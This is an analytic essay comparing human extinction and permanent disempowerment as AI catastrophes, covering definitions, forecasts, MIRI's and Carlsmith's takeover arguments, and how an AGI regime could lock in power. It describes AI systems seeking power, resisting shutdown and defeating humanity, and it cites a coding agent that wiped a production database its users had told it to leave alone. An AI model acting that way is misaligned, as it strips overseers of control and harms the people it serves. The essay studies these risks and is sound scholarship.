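# Human extinction and human disempowerment as separate categories of AI catastrophe

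## What extinction, loss of control and disempowerment mean

Researchers who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have different outcomes in mind. Human extinction is the death of every human being. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Loss of control can mean disempowerment, or something as small as one program ignoring an instruction to stop. The usual umbrella term, "existential risk", covers extinction and some of the other outcomes, though people often use it to mean extinction alone.

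Three imagined futures pull these outcomes apart:

- AI systems release an engineered disease, and every human being dies.
- AI systems turn against the companies that built them and seize the world's armies and power grids. People live on, perhaps comfortably, but never again decide anything that affects the course of civilization.
- People keep every legal right they have now. They still vote and own property. But AI systems do nearly all the work and prepare nearly every decision, and no vote or protest changes what happens. No AI system ever seized anything.

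Nearly everyone would call extinction a catastrophe. The future in which AI systems seize power is an AI takeover with survivors. The future in which people keep their rights but lose their influence is an extreme case of the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which AI gradually erodes human influence by replacing people in the economy, culture and the state. Whether either of these futures is a catastrophe depends on whether we judge catastrophes by the number of deaths, how good the remaining lives are, or who is in charge.

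### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", reserved it in *Existential Risks* (2002) for risks that are both global and "terminal". His examples of terminal outcomes include death or a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and genocide or permanent enslavement for a whole people. So from the start, the term could cover outcomes that the victims survive.

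In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Most later writers cite this definition. The paper sorts existential risks into four classes, defined in relation to technological maturity, by which Bostrom means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

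- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes three kinds: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which no one recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form". According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord also divides dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them: nobody wants an undesired dystopia,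 some want an enforced one, and most want a desired one.

An AI takeover with survivors fits best under flawed realization in Bostrom's scheme, or under enforced dystopia in Ord's if the AI systems count among those who want it. If the new rulers froze technology, it would instead be permanent stagnation. Gradual disempowerment could also be a flawed realization. In Ord's scheme, it could be an undesired dystopia, in which each company and government gains by replacing people with AI, but together they produce a world that none of them would have chosen. It could also be a desired dystopia, if people like how things turned out. If human influence began to erode only after a good start at technological maturity, Bostrom's label would be subsequent ruination.

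Extinction in the plain sense, the death of every human being, is a different category from extinction in Bostrom's sense. His definition covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which might well include AI systems that outlived humanity. If it does, the death of every human being would not by itself satisfy the extinction half of the definition. To meet the definition, it would have to count as a destruction of potential, which depends on what the AI systems went on to do. Ord's wording has the same feature, because he asks readers to include in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people bring into being, a stipulation that *Are existential risks just about humanity* examines. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence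 and sentience that made humans matter. Even replacement by AI systems without sentience might not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

### When survival still counts as catastrophe

Both definitions leave a judgement to make about any future with survivors: how much potential has gone? Greaves argues that "potential" only works as a criterion if it means expected value, the average of how good the possible futures are, weighted by how likely each one is. One version of the resulting test compares an event with immediate, painless extinction. Write E₀ for the expected value of the future before the event, E₁ for its expected value afterwards, and Eₓ for what it would have been had humanity gone extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

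E₀ − E₁ > α (E₀ − Eₓ)

where α is a large fraction, smaller than 1. In words, the event must destroy most of what extinction would have destroyed.

To see how the test treats survivors, suppose the future is worth 100 before the event and 0 after extinction, and α is 0.9, which sets the bar for an existential catastrophe at a loss of 90 points. An AI takeover that leaves people a diminished but decent existence worth 40 loses only 60 points, so it does not qualify, even though it is permanent. A takeover that leaves them in lasting misery worth −50 loses 150 points, which is worse than extinction. Permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe can therefore occur separately, since the first is defined by who holds power and the second by how much value the world has lost.

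Ord writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently ceded control of its future. He allows that, with luck, the result might be good or decent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that AI systems that shared human aims might make better decisions. This objection holds only if the AI systems do share those aims. But it shows that someone who calls every permanent loss of control a catastrophe needs a further premise, either that the AI systems would probably govern badly or that controlling its own future is part of what makes humanity's future valuable.

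### Deaths, power, speed and reversibility

The outcomes differ in four respects, which vary more or less independently. The table also includes two related cases. In a human takeover, a small group of people uses AI to seize lasting power over everyone else. In a loss of control over a model, a developer or user can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down one AI system.

| Outcome | Who dies | Who holds power afterwards | How fast | Way back |
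|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | No human; perhaps AI systems | Fast or slow | None |
| AI takeover with survivors | Some people, or nobody | AI systems | Abrupt in most accounts | None, if the AI systems keep their hold |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps nobody | AI systems and the institutions that run on them | Years or decades | Harder the longer it goes on |
| Human takeover | Some people, or nobody | A small group | Fast or slow | Depends on whether anyone can overthrow the group |
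| Loss of control over a model | Usually nobody | The same people as before | Possibly minutes | Often easy |

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. An AI system could disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. For instance, it might grow rich and pay people to work for it, which could leave their daily lives intact or even improve them.

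Under Bales's definition, a dictator does not disenfranchise humanity, because one human's whims still steer civilization. Human takeover therefore takes power from nearly everyone while leaving the species, in a thin sense, in charge. The objection that humans would no longer rule applies to AI takeover but not to a human dictatorship, while the objection that ordinary people would have no say applies to both.

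Extinction also stands apart because it is irreversible once everyone is dead, while calling any other outcome in the table permanent is a prediction. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of falling before humanity dies out. A definition that required recovery to be impossible would exclude this case. On the expected-value test, if the dictatorship itself is worth nothing and its fall would restore all 100 points, the future is worth 1 point in expectation. That is a loss of 99 points, so the event counts as an existential catastrophe. This seems the better verdict, but it means that people living through a takeover could be right, on the evidence they had, to call it an existential catastrophe and still see it end.

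Extinction also normally means disempowerment, because humans stop influencing anything once they die out. Bales notes one odd exception, in which people leave behind a plan that AI systems carry out after humanity is gone. People can be disempowered without dying out, as both futures with survivors show. Permanent disempowerment therefore cannot be much less likely than extinction, and it may be far more likely. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, writes of the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", which is logically correct because extinction is one way to be powerless. But an argument that AI will disempower humanity does not establish that anyone will die. That requires a separate argument about what the AI systems would do with their power.

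### Losing control of a model and losing control of the future

In the narrow sense, "loss of control" means losing control of a single AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term roughly this way. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) observe that such losses arguably happen already, and give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise treats control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

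The large sense of loss of control concerns society as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The deleted database falls far short of that. The definition covers both recoverable and irreversible cases, but only the irreversible ones are permanent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole incident response scheme on this distinction. It adds that irreversible cases would not always end in extinction, since some would leave humanity marginalized indefinitely.

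Definitions of loss of control in the large sense also differ on whether it includes people passively ceding control to AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this along with AI systems actively undermining control, so its definition covers gradual disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to the active kind and treats gradual disempowerment mostly as a separate topic, discussing over-reliance on AI partly under human autonomy.

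Loss of control in the small sense, over an AI system, can lead to loss of control in the large sense, over the world, but neither implies the other. An AI takeover would presumably start with a developer who can't shut a system down, but a company could also lose control of a model for an afternoon without any change in humanity's position. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as depending on who is supposed to have it and over what. Chin and colleagues complain that writers often assume a slide from losing control of AI systems to losing influence over the world without explaining how it would happen. Humanity could also lose control while every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly, if a small group used those systems to rule everyone else or if owners one by one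 handed over their decisions. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could even lose control without AI gaining any, if AI disrupted enough of what people depend on.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Discussions of AI catastrophe use the word "threshold" for three things, and readers can infer little about one from a figure or rule about another.

A forecast estimates the probability of an outcome. Ord reports in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book in the magazine Nautilus, that half of the respondents to a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers put at least a 5 percent probability on the long-term impact of human-level AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example of the outcome here, so a respondent who feared a permanent AI dictatorship and thought extinction very unlikely could have given the same answer as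 one who expected everybody to die.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds are meant to prompt action before harm occurs, so a model can cross one without harming anyone. They are hard to set for loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains difficult to judge when models become likely enough to undermine control that mandatory measures are justified, partly because separate capabilities may combine in ways researchers do not yet understand.

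A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, above which a law or framework treats a risk as catastrophic. Stix and colleagues use one to separate minor deviations from serious losses of control. They take it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They put existential catastrophe at the top of their scale, with an illustrative figure of about $550 trillion.

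Economic cost is a workable measure of harm for blackouts and pandemics, but a poor one for disempowerment. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. None describes a future in which people survive but permanently lose their say, and the authors explicitly leave human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. If people kept their rights but lost their influence, there might be no unusual deaths and the economy might boom, in which case the outcome would not reach any harm threshold that counts only deaths or dollars.

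## The case for counting extinction

Some people who warn about AI name extinction because they expect it, and others because it is the outcome their listeners are least likely to misunderstand. A person can have one of these reasons without the other. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would probably leave survivors might still want public warnings to mention only extinction, and someone nearly certain of extinction might campaign on job losses.

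### How an indifferent superintelligence would kill people

The best-known prediction of extinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same argument, roughly as follows.

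1. AI progress won't stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can make an AI system bigger by adding chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the human brain.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. This doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish keeps trying to win and changes its plan whenever its opponent gets in the way, and long, complicated tasks in the real world call for the same persistence.
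3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Developers adjust an AI system's internal numbers until it behaves well, but they can't read off what goals they have produced. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans ended up with a taste for junk food.
4. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals.
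5. It would win the resulting conflict. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, which fits nearly two centuries of thought into a week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow them down.
6. Everyone dies.

MIRI gives several reasons to expect people to die once an AI has won. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and a superintelligence could use the same matter and energy for something else. People might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a real rival even if people were not. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that this second reason makes the killing "overdetermined", since taking humanity apart is probably easier than preparing for whatever it builds next. Even an AI system that had nothing to fear from people might build self-replicating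 machinery so fast that waste heat and pollution made the Earth uninhabitable within months. The AI would not need to hate people to do any of this, and MIRI compares its attitude to builders' indifference to the crabgrass on a construction site. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" when AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends.

One objection is based on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading. Once cars could do the work of horses, the survival of horses depended on how fond people were of them.

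MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. We can see how much this demands by writing the argument as a product:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(wrong goals, if built) × P(it wins, if its goals are wrong) × P(everyone dies, if it wins)

If this is the only route to extinction, each factor has to be above 90 percent, because no factor can be lower than the product. If all four were equal, each would have to be about 97 percent. The product of the first three factors is the probability of an AI takeover, and only the fourth concerns death. Halving the fourth factor would halve the probability of extinction without changing the probability of takeover.

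Reviewing the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds it vivid but inconclusive. He asks how hard it is to align a superintelligence, that is, to give it the goals its developers intend. Evolution had no engineers who could pause it and run tests, and AI systems might help with the research. He also asks whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, given that companies could tighten their security and use other AI systems to watch it. And he points out that the world will not stand still before superintelligence arrives, since visible accidents and public alarm could bring regulation. These doubts are reasonable, and they make 90 percent look too confident. But all of them concern the first three factors. If Kraus is right, takeover is less likely, and extinction is less likely to the same degree. His doubts give no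 reason to expect that people would survive a takeover if one happened. (Critics who think AI systems might spare people are disputing the fourth factor.)

### Extinction needs less interpretation

Someone who rejects all of this as a forecast can still think that warnings should name extinction, because of how people interpret the alternatives. The post *Levels of Doom* observes that listeners tend to take "disempowerment" to mean either extinction, put politely, or a fairly nice world to live in. Many people are doing all right despite already feeling that they have no influence over the world, so a warning that AI will disempower humanity may not alarm them.

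The disagreement is about values as well as wording. The post defines a good future as one in which people are free to grow into something far beyond present-day humans, with no fixed limit on how much they can come to matter. By that standard, a comfortable life under kindly AI rulers is a terrible loss. Many people would gladly accept that life, and they could agree with the post on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

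*Levels of Doom* recommends keeping the extinction claim separate. In debate, people who are worried about everyone dying often talk about "existential risk" because the broader claim is easier to defend. A listener who doesn't mind disempowerment then discounts the whole warning, because it covers outcomes they consider fine. *Varieties of Doom* adds that mixing up outcomes also mixes up threat models, the accounts of what would cause the harm. If someone gives a 5 percent "p(doom)", or probability of doom, campaigners may treat the figure as support for a ban on AI research, whatever outcome that person had in mind.

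News coverage can easily blur the distinction between extinction and other outcomes. In September 2026, when warnings by Anthropic staff reached a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He expected that without better alignment "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that if so, "most people could die". Although the article was about extinction, he predicted only permanent loss of control, with mass death as a possible result.

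Extinction is clearer than disempowerment, but not perfectly clear. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, though Greaves's argument about worthy AI successors is an exception, and *Levels of Doom* mentions people who hope for superintelligence for its own sake and would accept some risk of extinction to get it. A commenter on the post recalls a poll that asked readers whether they would call it doom if everyone now alive had a happy life and died of old age, but no more babies were born. Humanity would go extinct in that future, though nobody would be killed.

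Taken literally, extinction is also too strict a threshold. A disaster that killed 99.9 percent of today's 8.3 billion people would not count, because about 8 million would survive. And no one could confirm that the threshold had been crossed, because no one would be left. A rule that has to trigger action therefore needs an earlier sign, though extinction can still name the outcome to prevent.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

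The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, mentions no AI risk other than extinction. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short preamble says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to make it common knowledge how many experts share that concern.

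The sentence is brief and doesn't specify the probability of extinction, its date, or whether the cause would be a rogue AI system or a terrorist using an obedient one, so people who disagreed about all of that could sign it. It also doesn't mention permanent disempowerment, let alone rank extinction above it. A signature therefore shows that someone takes the risk of extinction seriously, but not whether they would consider survival under AI rule acceptable. The AI researcher David Krueger does rank extinction first, arguing in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) that every other effort to make society resilient is meaningless if humanity dies out.

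Campaigners have since used the statement to win over politicians. Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that people had told the group lawmakers would never put their names to such strong wording. One in three of those she met did, publicly acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. She found it useless to open with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener would ask "How so?" and she would then have to prove it. Showing lawmakers the list of signatories worked better.

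This is decent evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't scare politicians off. It is weaker evidence that the word works better than the alternatives, because the lawmakers had already agreed to a meeting and nobody briefed a comparison group on disempowerment alone. García Martínez also raised loss of control in her briefings, citing a British minister who called it potentially "catastrophic". By the end of 2025, ControlAI reported a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who it said recognized superintelligence as a national security threat, a broader claim than that it risks extinction.

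Soares's own case for plain speaking rests mostly on honesty. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that people who fear superintelligence but talk about deepfakes or chatbot-assisted terrorism come across as confused or evasive, and that the remedies for those problems wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. He adds that there may not be enough time to lead the public gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones. In his experience, the indirect approach is also unnecessary. At one dinner where guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists, an elected official said he was more worried about self-improving AI leading to a superintelligence that wipes everyone out. The official thought developers could create such a superintelligence within three years. These are an advocate's anecdotes, but they agree with García Martínez's findings.

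### Answering "But how?"

The statement names an outcome but no cause, so García Martínez's listeners wanted to know how it would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer that question. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and they classify cases by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, one or more individuals, or an AI system. The paper includes a story for each category. Every omnicide fits at least one category, and a case that fits several goes into the first that applies.

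| Who intends to kill | How people die in the story | Do people lose power to AI first? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections; solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Yes |
| A state | Automated drone fleets answer every border violation with a larger attack, until the war is global | Partly; leaders struggle to call the drones off |
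| An institution | A robotics company under attack by governments releases a pathogen and holds back the vaccine | No |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | No |
| An AI system | Two AI systems win a war, keep the survivors entertained, and later harvest them as raw material | Yes |

The stories show that extinction could happen in many ways, though Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to them. The stories about the robotics company and the terrorists matter most for the choice of category, because humans do the killing in both and no AI system escapes anyone's control. A warning about extinction covers these cases, while a warning only about AI takeover would miss them. However, in the stories that begin with robots winning rights or AI systems winning a war, people lose the power to save themselves well before they die,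 so anyone trying to prevent those deaths would have to act before that loss.

Omnicide and extinction overlap but are not the same. An omnicide can leave a few survivors. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because they consider killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

### Doubting extinction alone

The main objection to naming extinction is that sceptics who doubt the most extreme outcome can then ignore the warning without considering anything milder. An essay in the magazine Noema accepts that misuse of AI could cause "massive death" but regards extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely. Readers who wanted to know whether AI will kill everyone could finish the essay reassured, without asking whether AI might take over and leave them alive.

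*Levels of Doom* replies that even if some AI systems cared about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form, many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still hold and make disempowerment nearly inevitable. An objection that works only against extinction therefore misses the point, at least for anyone who thinks disempowerment is about as bad. The objection that AI systems might be a little bit kind has this flaw, but Kraus's doubts do not, because they count against takeover itself.

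Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that survival would be much comfort. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The chance that a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed is no reason to drink it. Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, suggests that an AI system with some fondness for people might edit them to suit its other preferences.

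Some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction still take the possibility seriously. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book while describing himself as sceptical that AI's current course leads to extinction. He still wanted precautions against the worst case.

The reply works, but it weakens the case for making extinction the outcome that counts. It defends the warning by pointing out that disempowerment would be terrible too, and if that is true, disempowerment deserves its own warning. Soares's appeal to honesty supports the same conclusion. If people who expect everyone to die should say so, then people who expect humanity to survive without power should warn about that instead.

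## The case for counting permanent loss of control

Someone who expects AI systems to take over, but is unsure whether they would kill anyone, needs a definition of catastrophe that doesn't depend on deaths. Carlsmith provides one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He breaks the worry about AI takeover into six premises and gives each a rough probability of coming true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones do.

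1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. (65%)
2. There are strong incentives to build them. (80%)
3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy. (40%)
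4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40%)
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 percent. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

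All six of Carlsmith's premises could be true without anyone being killed. The last is a value judgement, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, whereas MIRI's argument ends with the prediction that people would die once an AI had won. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his first five premises multiply to 5.4 percent, the implied probability of permanent disempowerment by this route, and including the sixth lowers the result only to 5.1 percent. He therefore treats permanent disempowerment as nearly equivalent to catastrophe, though he admits that he hasn't thought about the sixth premise very much.

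Carlsmith's report treats killing as one way an AI system might gain power. A system might use destruction, coercion or even extinction to remove human opposition, but it might also rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. Developers might even train away a system's willingness to harm people directly but leave its tendency to gather power. Carlsmith would call a takeover by that system a catastrophe, but a warning about extinction alone would not cover it.

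He doesn't require a single AI system to rule the world either. His criterion is whether humans "have been left out". He points out that no one person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans.

The comparison with chimpanzees helps to answer a criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The paper argues that even if power would be useful to AI systems, one must also show that they care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to get it. That is a fair demand of any scenario in which one AI system plans the whole takeover. It has less force if many systems each take some power, because then none of them has to accept that outcome. Humans likewise disempowered chimpanzees without ever deciding to do so.

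Warnings about extinction often rest on arguments that AI could disempower humanity. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, opens with the 2023 statement and asks whether AI could really cause human extinction. Its core claims, however, are only that AI systems could disempower humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe.

### One forecaster, three answers

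In 2023, Paul Christiano published his probabilities of bad outcomes from AI, because some people had misunderstood numbers he had given on a podcast and he wanted to separate dying from having a bad future. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would take over without killing everyone. By a takeover he meant that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build ones that share human values or care a lot about helping. He allowed that this future might not be objectively terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, and he expected that to be pretty bad on average.

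Christiano also distinguished dying now from dying later. AI might not kill anyone itself but speed up technological change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his figures and shows how they fit together. "Powerful AI" here means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

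| Question | Christiano's answer in 2023 | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems take over? | 22% | 15% for systems that people build; 7% for smarter systems that those AI systems build later |
| Will most people die within ten years of powerful AI? | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Will humanity have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years? | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

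Christiano could truthfully have given 20, 22 or 46 percent as his probability of doom, depending on what the word meant. The 20 percent is for most people dying within ten years, the 22 percent is for AI takeover, and the 46 percent is for a broader category that includes both. Mass death and takeover overlap by only 11 points. In the other 11 points of takeover risk, most people are still alive after ten years, and the other 9 points of mass death involve no takeover. Most people survive the decade in 26 of the 46 points. None of the three figures is a probability of extinction, because by "most people" he meant more than half.

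Christiano gave these numbers "0.5 significant figures" and said they changed from day to day, so the gap between 20 and 22 isn't meaningful. He has since spoken more urgently about takeover. The structure of the list matters more than the values. In the discussion under the post, he said that the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover, because no outside feedback would bring things back on course. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 10, 50 or 90 percent, but said it made little difference to his own priorities, because a world run by AI systems that didn't care much about people already looked bad enough to him.

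### Could losing control turn out well?

Carlsmith's sixth premise fails if the AI systems that take over create a good future. Some people expect this because they think any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith is not convinced, because a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets smarter, even after it learns what humans mean by "good". He takes other grounds for optimism more seriously, for instance that the AI systems might be conscious and happy, or might partly share human aims.

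*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that pessimists are picturing a stereotype, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its main evidence is a Twitter poll, which is weak, but the question is a good one. The post quotes an earlier essay in which Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems would make good successors to humanity. He warned against thinking of them as our children, because comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe might not do anything worthwhile. He guessed that AI systems flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value that people lose by failing to align them, but added that more thought could move that figure to zero or above 90 percent.

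Suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 100, a future under unaligned AI is worth 25, and extinction is worth 0. A takeover by unaligned AI then loses 75 points. If Greaves's test requires a loss of at least 90 points, the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, although it destroys three-quarters of the value that extinction would destroy. Carlsmith's 95 percent therefore depends partly on how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe.

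Others would hand over control deliberately. Forethought, a research organization, has published a case for leaving the future to AI systems that pursue the good. One argument is that the future will probably fall far short of its best by default, so a handover only has to improve on that outcome. Another is that human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway. A third is that people could strike a deal in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space, while AI systems use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

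Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the gathering that he wanted AI to be "just a tool for us". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that ideologies welcoming replacement by AI will spread because thinking about the risks is painful and these ideologies offer relief. This may explain the appeal of such views, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

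Carlsmith answers that he is only talking about unintentional disempowerment. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build. Such systems might have interests that matter morally, and perhaps legitimate claims to political rights, so sharing power with them could eventually be the right thing to do. But he wants people to make that choice "on purpose, with full knowledge" of what they are doing and why. Someone could accept Forethought's case for a handover and still agree with him that a takeover would be a disaster.

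A deliberate handover also requires some way to check the successors' values, and nobody can yet guarantee them. Forethought's case concerns AI systems that pursue the good. AI systems that take over against their developers' intentions don't have the goals their developers meant to give them, so a good outcome would depend on luck.

### Would it be bad in itself?

Suppose AI systems take over and, by luck, treat people kindly. Whether something has still gone wrong depends partly on what makes power legitimate. Bales uses the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so the coach has power over them without disempowering them. One plausible sign of illegitimate power, which amounts to domination, is that its holder could use it against people's interests.

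On a view that Bales takes from the philosophers Philip Pettit and Robert Sparrow, a ruler can dominate people without using its power over them. AI rulers who could do whatever they liked to people would dominate them even if they never did anything unkind. This is the most direct argument that losing control is bad in itself. Bales doesn't commit himself to it, and says that some cases of disempowerment might be desirable. Readers who care only about how people's lives go can reject this argument.

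Wanting to control everything isn't obviously reasonable. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's observation that self-control is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. On that reasoning, humanity has a strong claim to run its own affairs and a weaker one to rule over AI systems that might have interests of their own. Humanity would lose much less if AI systems took the distant stars but left human civilization to develop in its own way than if they reshaped human civilization to suit themselves.

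Another objection is that most people already feel powerless, so it may be hard to see what they would lose. Chin and colleagues mention an author who goes further and argues that humanity never had control and so can't lose it.

This argument treats control as all or nothing, which Chin and colleagues reject. Someone with no say over national policy may still control much of their own life. Disenfranchisement, in Bales's sense, happens to the species as a whole, and people still make the decisions that shape civilization even if one voter may change nothing.

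Ordinary people also matter to those in charge, because every government so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Rulers with AI systems to do that work could ignore ordinary people. The objection is stronger for people under a cruel dictator, because they have little to lose if the dictator loses power to an AI.

### Why the loss could be permanent

People have lost power before and won it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both its influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough, because people might still be able to overrule the AI systems, replace them, or use their institutions to change the arrangement.

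*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) lists what has ended governments in the past and examines whether the same things would still end a regime run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

- Foreign powers invade. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.
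- Leaders grow old and die. AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would make them hard to assassinate. This may matter less than it seems, since one analysis found that the average dictator would last only about four years longer without ageing.
- Supporters desert or stage a coup. AI systems could replace the soldiers and security forces.
- The population rebels. A regime with enough loyal AI systems could watch everyone and outnumber any rebels.
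- New technology shifts the balance of power. A regime that was already dominant could probably stop a weaker group from using an invention to overtake it.

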